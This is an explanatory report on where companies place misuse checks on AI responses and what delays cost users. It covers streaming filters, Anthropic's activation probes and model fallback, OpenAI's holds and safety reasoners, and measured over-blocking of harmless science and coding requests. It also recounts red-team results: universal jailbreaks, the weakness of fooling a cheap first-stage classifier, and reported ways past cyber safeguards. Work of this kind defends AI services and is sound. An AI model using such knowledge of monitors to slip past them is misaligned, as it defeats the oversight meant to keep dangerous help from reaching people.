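# Delaying AI model responses for misuse review: benefits, user costs and evidence from payments

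## How an AI response is served and where a misuse check can go

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft sell access to large language models, the systems that answer questions in a chat window or do work inside other companies' software. In a small share of requests, users seek help with serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons, and the companies run checks to find these requests. Most checks are done by classifiers, smaller models that sort text into permitted and forbidden. Some are done by full language models, and a few by people. A careful check usually takes longer than a crude one, so someone has to decide whether to make users wait for the result.

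One view is that a check must finish within the normal response time, because nearly all users are harmless and should notice nothing. Another is that the company should withhold a risky response until a slower check finishes, because nobody can take back dangerous instructions once someone has read them. A third option is for the company to respond immediately, review its records later, and act against accounts that misuse the service.

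### From submission to the last word

When a user submits a question, the request goes to the company's servers and waits in a queue until a processor is free. The model then reads the prompt, a step engineers call prefill, and produces its first token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes the rest of the response token by token. Most chat products stream the text, showing it as the model writes it, so the user can start reading long before the response is complete. Once the model stops, the company may keep a copy of the request and the response.

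Latency is the time a user waits for a response, or for the next part of it. SemiAnalysis, in *Latency*, divides the wait for streamed text into the time to first token, which covers queueing and processing the prompt, and the time per output token, which determines how fast the rest arrives. The total wait also depends on the length of the response, so a single latency figure can hide the part that users notice.

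Suppose the first token takes half a second, the model then writes 50 tokens a second, and the response runs to 600 tokens. The user has the full response after about 12.5 seconds. If a one-second check runs before the model starts, the time to first token triples to 1.5 seconds, but the total time grows by only 8%. If the same check runs on the finished response, and the user sees nothing until it passes, the first word appears after 13.5 seconds. About 12 of the 13 extra seconds before the first word come from hiding the text while the model writes it.

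### How to score a check

Four numbers used to describe how well a check works are easy to mix up. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the base rate, the harmful share of all traffic, is 0.1%. Suppose a check flags 9 of the 10 harmful requests and 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, is about 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is 9 out of 109, or about 8%.

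A check can be right about 99% of harmless users and still be wrong about most of the users it stops. Recall, the share of misuse the check catches, also means little on its own, because a company can raise it by flagging more people. Any claim that a longer check catches more misuse should therefore include the change in the false positive rate.

### Before the model writes anything

An inline check can stop a response before or during delivery, and the earliest it can run is before the model starts generating. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a library of ready-made checks for developers, supports checks on both input and output. A developer can make the model wait for an input check or start both at the same time. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises waiting when starting the model would be too costly or risky, and starting both together when low latency matters more than some wasted computation.

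When a prompt fails a check, the user sees an error. Microsoft's *Content filtering* explains that Azure, the company's cloud service, which sells access to OpenAI's models among others, returns code 400, the web's standard response to a bad request. If the model waited for the check before responding, no harmful text can have reached the user, because the model hasn't generated any.

But a check at this point has to predict the model's response from the prompt alone. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how often prompts lead to harmful responses. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and had another model judge the 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs, after comparing that judge with two human annotators on 1,050 of them. About half of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only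 509 of the 6,000 (8.5%) drew a harmful response from any of the seven models, and only 18 drew one from all seven.

They then tuned five classifiers and tested each with and without the response. With the prompt alone, four of them had a precision of 46% to 49%, so more than half of what they blocked was safe. When the response was included, their precision rose to between 58% and 64%. The precision of the fifth, a tuned version of Meta's Llama Guard, rose from 7% to 75%.

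The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompt checks. All five classifiers were trained on prompts together with responses, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that one trained only on prompts might do better. Many of the "malicious" prompts were also attempts to override a model's instructions, which is different from asking for help making a weapon. Still, it is hard to doubt that seeing the response helps, since most harmful prompts are refused.

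Precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, also depends on how common harmful exchanges are. About 3.6% of the pairs in the test were harmful. Given the full response, the tuned Llama Guard caught 88% of them, with a calculated false positive rate of roughly 1.1% and a precision of 75%. If only one exchange in a thousand were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 7.5%.

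### On the complete response

If the response holds most of the evidence, the safest course is to wait for all of it. This is the default in OpenAI's library. OpenAI, in *Streaming vs Blocking*, recommends it for uses where assurance and compliance come first: every check finishes before any text appears, and the user waits. The user sees a blank screen, and then either the whole response or a notice that something blocked it. The only harmful text that gets out is text the check failed to recognize. (OpenAI also delays streaming for some users it already suspects, and shows them nothing until an additional check passes.)

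In the library's other mode, streaming, input checks still run first, but the response then goes to the user immediately while the output checks run in parallel. OpenAI warns that violating content "may briefly appear" before a check triggers. A chat window can delete that text afterwards, but a program that records the stream as it arrives will keep it, and someone seeking forbidden instructions has good reason to use such a program.

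*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dilemma for any check that needs the finished text. The service can show the text at once and withdraw harmful output only after users have seen it, or hold the text back and add delay. Most commercial services now offer a compromise between the two.

### On buffered chunks

By default, Azure collects a streamed response in a buffer one chunk at a time, runs the filter on each chunk, and releases it if it passes. The user gets the response in bursts instead of word by word. If a chunk fails, the stream ends with an error and the user never sees that chunk.

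Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, has the same arrangement in Bedrock, its service for renting models. AWS calls it synchronous mode in *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* and makes it the default. The chunks can be very small. The standard interval in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) is 50 characters, less than a line of print. With a larger interval, there are fewer checks and the text arrives in longer bursts. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* sets a chunk size of 200 and a context size of 50, so each check also covers the end of the previous chunk.

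Microsoft's description of text that has come through this process as "fully vetted" is a little strong, because the filter approves each chunk based only on what the model has written so far. A dangerous recipe can look like ordinary chemistry for several paragraphs, so if the filter first objects at the ninth chunk, the user has already received the first eight.

### In parallel with the stream

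Azure customers can choose an asynchronous filter instead. The text then goes out token by token with no added latency from the filter, which checks the text after it has been sent. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, or roughly 150 to 200 English words, and advises developers to redact what their application has already displayed.

In Microsoft's sample log, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", which the filter should stop as copyrighted. The words start to arrive before the filter sends a stop signal, which applies to characters 65 to 1,056 of the text already sent. Bedrock's asynchronous mode works in the same way. AWS blocks later chunks once the scan finds a problem, but the earlier ones have already been sent.

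AWS's synchronous mode makes the text wait for the scan, so the scan can stop more of the harmful text. AWS says that this mode "provides better accuracy", but "accuracy" seems the wrong word, because nothing in its account suggests that the scan classifies text more accurately when the text waits.

Anthropic can also use a classifier to stop a response midway. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the stream then ends with the stop reason "refusal" and a category such as "cyber", and the user keeps the text that has already arrived. The developer must remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation, because further requests in it will otherwise be refused too.

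Researchers have tried to shorten the leak by making the monitor decide sooner. Li and colleagues built one that scores each new token and stops the response after a set number of harmful ones. Lowering that number stops harmful text earlier but also stops more harmless text. Their monitor came close to the performance of checks on complete responses after seeing, on average, the first 18% of the tokens, or about 108 tokens of the 600-token response above. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) also waits for repeated signs of harm in its tests, counting a response as unsafe only after two unsafe judgments in a row. Mishra and colleagues' classifiers, given 30% of the response, reached about 85% to 95% of the score they achieved with all of it.

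These results are encouraging for the prospect of checks that users don't notice, but they have two limitations. In Li and colleagues' data, harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the response, so a monitor that stops a response early is predicting text the model has not yet generated. Also, about 44% of the responses in that dataset are harmful. A monitor that does well there could still raise an unmanageable number of false alarms in a real service, where harmful responses are probably much rarer.

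### When a check does not finish

A misuse check with a time limit may not finish, so whoever sets the limit must also decide what happens to cases too hard to settle in time. If Azure's filter is down or cannot finish in time, Microsoft lets the request complete without filtering and includes an error message in the result for the developer. OpenAI's library also lets a request continue by default when a check fails to run, though OpenAI's *Quickstart* includes a strict mode that raises an error instead. For authorized cybersecurity work, however, OpenAI advises against letting an action go ahead if its review times out.

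### On records, afterwards

Review afterwards means examining requests and responses after delivery, so it cannot stop a response from reaching the user. Most users never learn that it exists. It does, however, allow many requests to be examined together. On Azure, Microsoft scores each customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behavior looks deliberate, as with repeated attempts to break the model's rules. It then sends a sample of the flagged exchanges for further review, by default to a language model. Employees step in when the automated result is too uncertain. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and usually offers a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension.

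This kind of review can use prompts that the model refused. Such prompts are harmless by Mishra and colleagues' measure, but they may be the best evidence of what a user is trying to do. Human reviewers depend on stored text, however, and Microsoft exempts some approved customers with confidential data from storage and human review. It acknowledges that detection may be less accurate for these customers.

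### When the model acts as well as writes

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many model calls and actions, so it goes through the timeline repeatedly. Microsoft therefore allows checks at four points: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, what the tool returns, and the final output. The tool call matters most for timing, because a filter may remove a bad paragraph before the user finishes reading it but cannot undo a command that has deleted a database. OpenAI's input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and its output checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer, so OpenAI tells developers to put a check next to any tool that can do damage.

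### Three kinds of waiting

People who argue about delay often treat very different waits as the same. A pause of seconds happens during a conversation, while the user is still looking at the screen. Buffering causes short pauses of this kind, and a blocking check on a finished response causes a longer one.

A hold, which means withholding a response until a further check finishes, can last hours if a person does the check. OpenAI's kit for building agents already supports waits like this. A run can stop before a sensitive step such as canceling an order, the developer's application can store the run's state, and the same run resumes whenever someone approves. But the approver acts for the developer and judges whether the agent should take that step. In a misuse review, an AI company's own staff would have to read a stranger's request and decide whether the stranger is dangerous, a job that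 is much harder to staff.

Customers can also submit batch jobs, which are files of requests to be processed later, usually at a discount. Azure stores them until it has spare capacity. Anthropic's classifiers can refuse requests in a batch just as they do in a chat, and the refusals are returned with the finished results. Because customers aren't waiting for the first token of a batch job, a company could add several minutes of checking and they might never notice. That isn't evidence of how they would react to the same delay in a chat.

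## The case for checking within normal response time

Nearly everyone who sends requests to an AI model is harmless, so a company that delays responses to look for misuse mostly delays harmless people. Defenders of fast inline checks argue that this delay is unnecessary. The company can check the prompt, the response so far and the model's internal signals while the model is still writing. Only a small share of requests look suspicious, so the company can check those a second time, more carefully, without slowing the rest. If the two checks together catch almost all misuse, a longer delay would mostly mean reviewing the same text again.

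Fast checks stop dangerous text before anyone uses it, and they don't require staff to read users' conversations. They also work for customers with zero data retention, whose requests and responses the company doesn't store.

This case depends on how accurate a quick check can be. Some of the best public evidence comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on artificial examples that language models write from a "constitution", a document setting out which content to allow and which to block. The 2025 version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its practical use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs far less computation and covers only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

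### How Anthropic's system works

The older design used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The second judged each response without seeing the prompt, so it could miss a harmful passage that looks innocent without the question it answers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then judges the response in that context, a batch of tokens at a time, as the model writes. People hired to attack the system found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as they did with the old pair, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

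To reduce compute, the team built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier about three times its size. A flag from the small classifier triggers a second check rather than a refusal, so the team could set it to flag exchanges readily, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of a third of a unit for the small classifier plus a tenth for the large one, or about 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so any further saving had to come from the first stage.

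The next step was to replace the small classifier with an activation probe. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for that token. A higher score means harm is more likely. No second model has to read the text. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

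Scores vary widely from token to token, so a probe that relied on single scores could flag an ordinary chemistry lesson because of one alarming word. In training, the team therefore averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +8, the average is −3.25, and the probe still treats the passage as harmless. Only a run of suspicious tokens will change that. In live use, the team replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a running figure. The server then stores one number per response instead of the last 16 scores.

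In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

The probe, which takes little compute, still gets more than half the weight after the better classifier has run, because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, their scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe and the better classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. The team chose the best mixture using the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

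### What the numbers support

In December 2025 the team ran the finished system in a "shadow deployment" on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring live requests without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million requests, about 55,000 would get a second check and 500 would be stopped. These results are among the best evidence so far for inline checks, because the other 945,000 requests would face no delay beyond the probe's.

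| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Finished system with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The reported 40-fold cut in cost is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive design in the table. Relative to the rebuilt older design, the cut is about 29-fold. If the older design added 23% to the cost of running the model, the finished system would add less than 1%.

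Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the rebuilt older design already refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the finished one. So the probe made the system much cheaper to run but did not reduce refusals. In a separate test, it also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the Haiku classifier did. Still, even if all 500 flagged requests were harmless, the false positive rate would be only about one in 2,000.

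In a test of robustness, attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get the protected model to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The attackers found one such attack, after 30 hours of work, and none that drew answers to all eight.

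This is impressive, but a single discovery is statistically compatible with any rate from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the older design's 0.019. The two-stage cascade also got through its bounty program without giving up all eight answers, but experts working outside the program later found universal attacks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A figure like 1,700 hours therefore shows that breaking the system takes a lot of work, but it doesn't measure the system's recall on real misuse.

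A check that uses little compute isn't necessarily quick. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study of similar probes by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, explains where a delay could arise. A probe produces its score as the model writes, so it adds no wait. A separate classifier that checks the response lags behind it by at least one pass through its own network. A two-stage system delays only the requests it escalates, so at the 5.5% rate above, about one request in 18 might pause briefly.

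That study also identifies the main weakness of a cascade. If an attacker gets the low-compute first stage to classify a request as safe, the stronger second stage never checks it. A company can respond by lowering the first stage's threshold for escalation, but this sends more traffic to the second stage.

Pressure to keep any pause short is growing because models are getting faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast as normal. At that speed, a one-second check would add 19% to the total time for the 600-token response in the earlier example, instead of 8%.

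### Judging an unfinished response

All of this requires a check that can interpret a response before it is complete. Training a classifier to do this is difficult because each training exchange is usually labelled only as a whole. For example, two responses might open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, but one continues harmlessly and the other gives instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training would label the shared paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the classifier would wrongly learn to give it a 50% probability of being harmful.

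Cunningham and colleagues addressed this by making some mistakes in training count more than others. They weighted each position in the response in proportion to the exponential of its averaged score, so a position scoring +2 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −4. The probe receives almost no penalty for scoring the opening paragraph as harmless, even when the response later turns dangerous. It receives a heavy penalty for confidently flagging any part of a harmless response, which is appropriate because a single flag cuts off the rest of the response. Weighting and averaging each reduced successful attacks in their tests, and the two together worked best.

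Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight safety classifiers released in 2025, includes a streaming version, which is a separate model that classifies text token by token as it arrives. It labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe, so each service can decide how to treat controversial content.

Anthropic's probe and the monitor in *Predict, Don't React* both wait for repeated evidence, which lets some text through, but the amount can be small. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a service that always held back the newest 16 tokens would delay the start of the response by about a third of a second, which is hard to notice. The text would then appear at its usual speed. Neither this nor any other check of partial text would help with a response whose danger only becomes clear at the end.

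### Fable's alternative to a wait

Even with an excellent classifier, a company must decide what to do with the requests it flags. Refusing them annoys harmless users, and holding them for review makes those users wait. For Claude Fable 5, launched on June 9, 2026, Anthropic passed flagged requests to a weaker model. When the classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or apparently aimed at distillation (training a rival model on Fable's responses), Claude Opus 4.8 responded instead, and the user saw a notice. Opus is less useful to an attacker, so the company could respond without first determining the user's intent.

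These details had changed by October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology and chemistry requests on Fable 5 and 5.1 then went to the newer Opus 5, while requests about offensive hacking techniques still went to Opus 4.8. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, and it may switch again if it still contains the original request. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can rewrite the request or manually send it to a weaker model. Developers using Fable through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

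The handover is quick, but the user waits for a first token twice because Opus has to process the conversation from the beginning. If the classifier triggers the handover midway through Fable's response, the user has already read part of it. The added delay is still ordinary, and much shorter than a wait for a human reviewer.

Weakening the response without telling the user would be even smoother, and Anthropic briefly tried it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that the company announced at launch that it would quietly limit Fable's help with developing advanced AI models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It dropped the secrecy within 48 hours. Users can rephrase a request, complain or go elsewhere only if they know they received a fallback or a weakened response.

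### Whether quick checks over-block

The main objection to checking within normal response time is that a check with no time to resolve a doubt will tend to decide against the user. Fable is the best case for examining this objection because Anthropic admits to over-blocking.

At launch, the company said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A rate near that limit would be perhaps a hundred times the 0.05% of requests in the shadow deployment, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the difference probably comes from the range of subjects covered. The classifiers in the shadow deployment looked for help with a few kinds of weapon, while Fable's had to cover hacking, distillation and most of biology and chemistry. The best result for inline checks comes from a narrow subject, and their defenders shouldn't expect it to hold for a broad one.

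A session can also contain anywhere from one request to hundreds. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that a 5% rate is comfortable for someone asking questions in a chat but has different consequences for an agent working alone for eight hours. Suppose an average session has ten requests, 5% of sessions trigger a fallback, and each request carries the same independent risk. Each request then has about a 0.5% chance of triggering a fallback, and a job with 200 requests has a 64% chance of triggering at least one. Real requests aren't independent, and a job far from any sensitive subject may never trigger one. But Anthropic's classifiers also examine files, search results and other material the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

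Complaints came quickly. The developer Addy Osmani thought the safeguards had a reasonable purpose but found "the false-positive radius around a flagged query" too wide. One request that Fable handed to Opus was for a statistics calculator for clinical trial data. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, describes security researchers' frustration that simple tasks such as analyzing code set off the filters.

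*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports the clearest measurement, made by the testing company Vals AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus could answer the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when Vals counted each refusal as a failure. The classifiers must therefore have stopped at least 37.6% of these harmless exam questions.

Both sides can use this result. The false positive rate is very high for science students, but with the fallback on, Fable still came second among all the models tested, because Opus answered most of the refused questions correctly. Wrongly flagging an exam question therefore did the user little harm. It would do more harm on work that Fable can do and Opus can't, which is presumably why people choose Fable.

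The false positives seem to have had little to do with how quickly the classifier checked each request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Over the summer, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. None of the changes described gave the classifier more time to check each request.

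Cybersecurity has gone less smoothly. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its launch, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic then suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the method had not given access to any capability unique to Fable. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

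This was in addition to Anthropic's "safety margin", the probably harmless requests it deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic had already made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A margin like this makes sense when a missed attack is much worse than a needless interruption. If a company thinks it is 1,000 times as bad, it should stop every request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even though 999 out of 1,000 requests right at that threshold will be innocent. The same priorities would lead the company to use the same threshold for a slow check. A better check, whether fast or slow, can reduce the number of harmless requests that are stopped.

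Falling back to Opus disrupts users less than a refusal does, so the company can justify interrupting more of them. The fallback may therefore lead to more false positives, even though it makes each one less disruptive.

Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply through Anthropic's verification programs for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model for vetted users. The launch figure of under 5% applies to Fable 5 before the classifiers changed, not to 5.2. Anthropic's October guidance for Fable 5 and 5.1 suggests that most of the remaining trouble was in cybersecurity. Anthropic warned people doing security work to expect high fallback rates. It also charged users for biology, distillation and AI development requests blocked before any output, on the ground that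 false positives were rarest in those areas, but didn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage.

Cybersecurity may be harder to judge from text. A professional who tests a company's defenses with permission and a criminal breaking in may send the same request. In its account of its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authority. It plans to block most such requests until it can better identify legitimate users. On other models, it has begun to use some of what it knows about customers, and it says that "account trust signals" help reduce false positives on Opus 5 and 5.5.

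The argument for quick checks is weakest when the missing fact is the user's identity. Even so, a slower reading of the same conversation won't supply that fact, and a company can verify regular customers in advance so that an inline check can look up the answer almost instantly. The remaining problem is a new user with an urgent and legitimate request. The company can only find out more by asking, which takes longer than a normal response.

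## The case for holding risky responses until a deeper check finishes

A company that is unsure about a response can hold it until a slower, better check finishes, instead of sending or refusing it immediately. Harmless users wait longer but still get the full response, and the check, if it works, blocks responses to people seeking dangerous help.

The value of holding a response depends on how bad the wait is and how good the deeper check is. The company that thinks a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal can count the refusal as one unit of harm and the attack as 1,000. If a quick check gives a response a 0.1% chance of being harmful, sending it does one unit of harm on average (0.1% of 1,000). Refusing it also does about one unit, because the user is almost certainly harmless.

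Suppose a deeper check catches 90% of the harmful responses it reads and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones, and that a pause of a few seconds is a hundredth as bad as a refusal. Holding the response then does about 0.16 units of harm: 0.1 from the attacks the check misses, 0.05 from the harmless users it stops, and 0.01 from the wait.

On these assumptions, holding is best when the chance of harm is between about 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 107. The company should send the response if the chance is lower and refuse at once if it is higher, because a 10% chance of missing an attack is then too much to risk. If the wait is long enough to be half as bad as a refusal, the range narrows to between about 1 in 1,640 and 1 in 220.

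The 5% figure is probably optimistic, because the only harmless responses that reach the deeper check are ones that already look suspicious. Nearly all the benefit of waiting comes from the quality of the deeper check, so waiting achieves nothing if that check is no better than the quick one.

### Holding a response before it starts

OpenAI offers the best working example because it has described its holds in some detail. Its developer guide presents delayed streaming as an "initial, lower-consequence intervention" for a user who may be violating its policies. OpenAI runs additional checks before the user sees any text. Streaming begins if the response passes; otherwise the request stops and no text appears. The guide advises developers to add a loading spinner so that the wait doesn't look like a fault.

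Holding a response is a mild step compared with the block that can follow. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier that a developer's software attaches to the user's requests, and it says it currently has no way to unblock one. A company should want strong evidence before doing something it can't undo, but it needs much less to make someone wait. A hold therefore suits the early stage, when the company only suspects misuse.

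But the user is treated as suspicious, so someone who once asked an alarming question may also have to wait for help with a cover letter. How long they wait depends on what the additional check reads, which the guide doesn't specify. If it reads only the prompt, the user waits only for the check. If it needs the finished response, the user also waits for the model to write it, which added about 12 seconds before the first word in the earlier 600-token example.

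### Pausing a response midway

With GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI added a hold that can begin partway through a response. Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, describes the design for Sol and Terra.

OpenAI's activation classifiers monitor the model's internal signals as it writes, much as Anthropic's probe does. When the signals suggest the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is, OpenAI blocks the rest of the response. Otherwise, the stream resumes. OpenAI reserves this process for higher-risk uses, and it has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ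 between models.

Holding only the responses that a classifier flags lets most users' text flow at full speed. Take the same 600-token response, which normally finishes after about 12.5 seconds. If the classifier flags it halfway through and the separate check takes three seconds, the user's text stops for three seconds. The response can still finish on time if the model keeps writing during the pause, because the server can then release the 150 tokens it has saved up. If the model stops too, the response finishes three seconds late.

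Pausing a response also limits how much harmful text reaches the user. An asynchronous filter lets text keep streaming during the check, so a slower check lets more through. If the response instead pauses as soon as the activation classifiers flag it, the deeper check can take longer without releasing more text. The user still keeps whatever arrived before the pause, and the response never pauses if the classifiers fail to flag it.

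All three models also have a two-tier system that scans messages in every conversation. The first tier is a fast topical classifier that checks only whether the content concerns either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. A small model can do this because recognizing a subject is much easier than recognizing intent. Sol and Terra have more than one such classifier, and if any of them flags the content, it goes to the second tier.

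The second tier is a safety reasoner, a language model that reasons through a written policy before judging whether content breaks it. It identifies which threat category, if any, a response belongs to, and blocks the response if that category is high-risk. Some blocked content has legitimate uses, and OpenAI allows part of it for vetted users.

OpenAI describes an explicit pause only for the activation classifiers. The reasoner can block a response in real time, but the card doesn't specify how much of the response a user might see first, so it's unclear how much OpenAI holds back.

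### How a safety reasoner works

OpenAI keeps its internal reasoner private, but in October 2025 it released two similar open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains how they work and how well they performed.

The operator gives a reasoning model a written policy and the content to judge. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then labels the content. The operator can set how much effort the model puts into reasoning, and can read the reasoning afterwards to see why it chose that label. To change a rule, the operator can edit the policy, whereas an ordinary classifier learns its rules from labelled examples and usually has to be retrained on new ones.

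In its main test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the model's labels were right under every policy. OpenAI's internal reasoning model scored 52.2%, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and GPT-5 in its thinking mode 43.2%. The general-purpose model that OpenAI adapted to make the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 32.5%.

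These scores look poor partly because the test is strict. If a model judged each of ten policies correctly 94% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only about 54% of the time. The comparison with GPT-5 is more informative. OpenAI was surprised that such small models could beat GPT-5, and they probably did so because they were trained for this particular job. On two simpler sets of content, however, the internal reasoner, the two safeguard models and GPT-5 all scored within about three points of each other.

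A reasoner is slow because it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If it writes 300 tokens at 100 tokens a second, each verdict takes three seconds, and making every user wait for one would lengthen the 12.5-second response by 24%. Generating this reasoning also takes far more computation than running an activation probe.

OpenAI therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what its internal reasoner will assess. If they send it one message in 20, the three-second check adds an average of 0.15 seconds per message, but the whole delay falls on the one message that is checked. Even OpenAI, whose holds are the best described of any company's, sometimes decides that the wait isn't worth it. It then runs the reasoner asynchronously to keep latency low and steps in later if the reasoner finds something unsafe.

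OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still classify content better than gpt-oss-safeguard does from a policy alone. If a company has plenty of past cases, the quick check may therefore be more accurate, and holding a response for the reasoner would add little. Waiting for the reasoner is probably worthwhile for newer kinds of misuse, which have few labelled examples. The version in GPT-5.6 also had special training, which may narrow its gap with those classifiers.

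### How much the GPT-5.6 system catches

OpenAI tested the two tiers together, from the first flag to the final decision. Recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity.

| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on responses | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Both overall figures are higher than the separate figures for prompts and responses, presumably because a conversation counts as caught if the system flags either part. Checking both parts adds about five points to checking responses alone in biology, but less than one point in cybersecurity. When the system misses a cybersecurity response, it seems to have usually missed the prompt too, and it misses both in nearly one in five cases.

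OpenAI meant the test to be hard. It included borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behavior the company hadn't yet seen in use. Subject experts and employees validated the examples. The results therefore don't measure what share of real misuse the system stops. Blatant requests are probably easier to catch than the test cases. The test also couldn't include misuse that nobody at OpenAI has noticed or imagined, which may be harder to catch.

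A more serious problem is that OpenAI reports no false positive rate with the 94.8% recall, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless responses the system would stop to achieve it.

OpenAI argues that a system can miss some cases and still be useful because severe harm takes many steps. It expects someone making a biological weapon to need repeated help with problems, and a serious cyberattack to need dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If the check caught only 20% of harmful steps, and each catch was independent, an attacker would have about a 1% chance of getting 20 steps through.

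The steps aren't independent, because a trick that gets one request past the check may work on the next. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It took the best one its automated search had found and tried it on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The attack succeeded on 83.0% of them with blocking turned off and 10.0% with blocking on. After further repairs, the rate was zero. The fall to 10.0% is more informative than the later zero, because OpenAI made the repairs after it had found this attack.

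The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, still found general ways past the cyber safeguards in every round of testing reported in the card. A longer hold won't fix this if the same trick gets past both the quick check and the deeper one. The deeper check has to use information that the quick check doesn't, such as the written policy or the user's earlier conversations.

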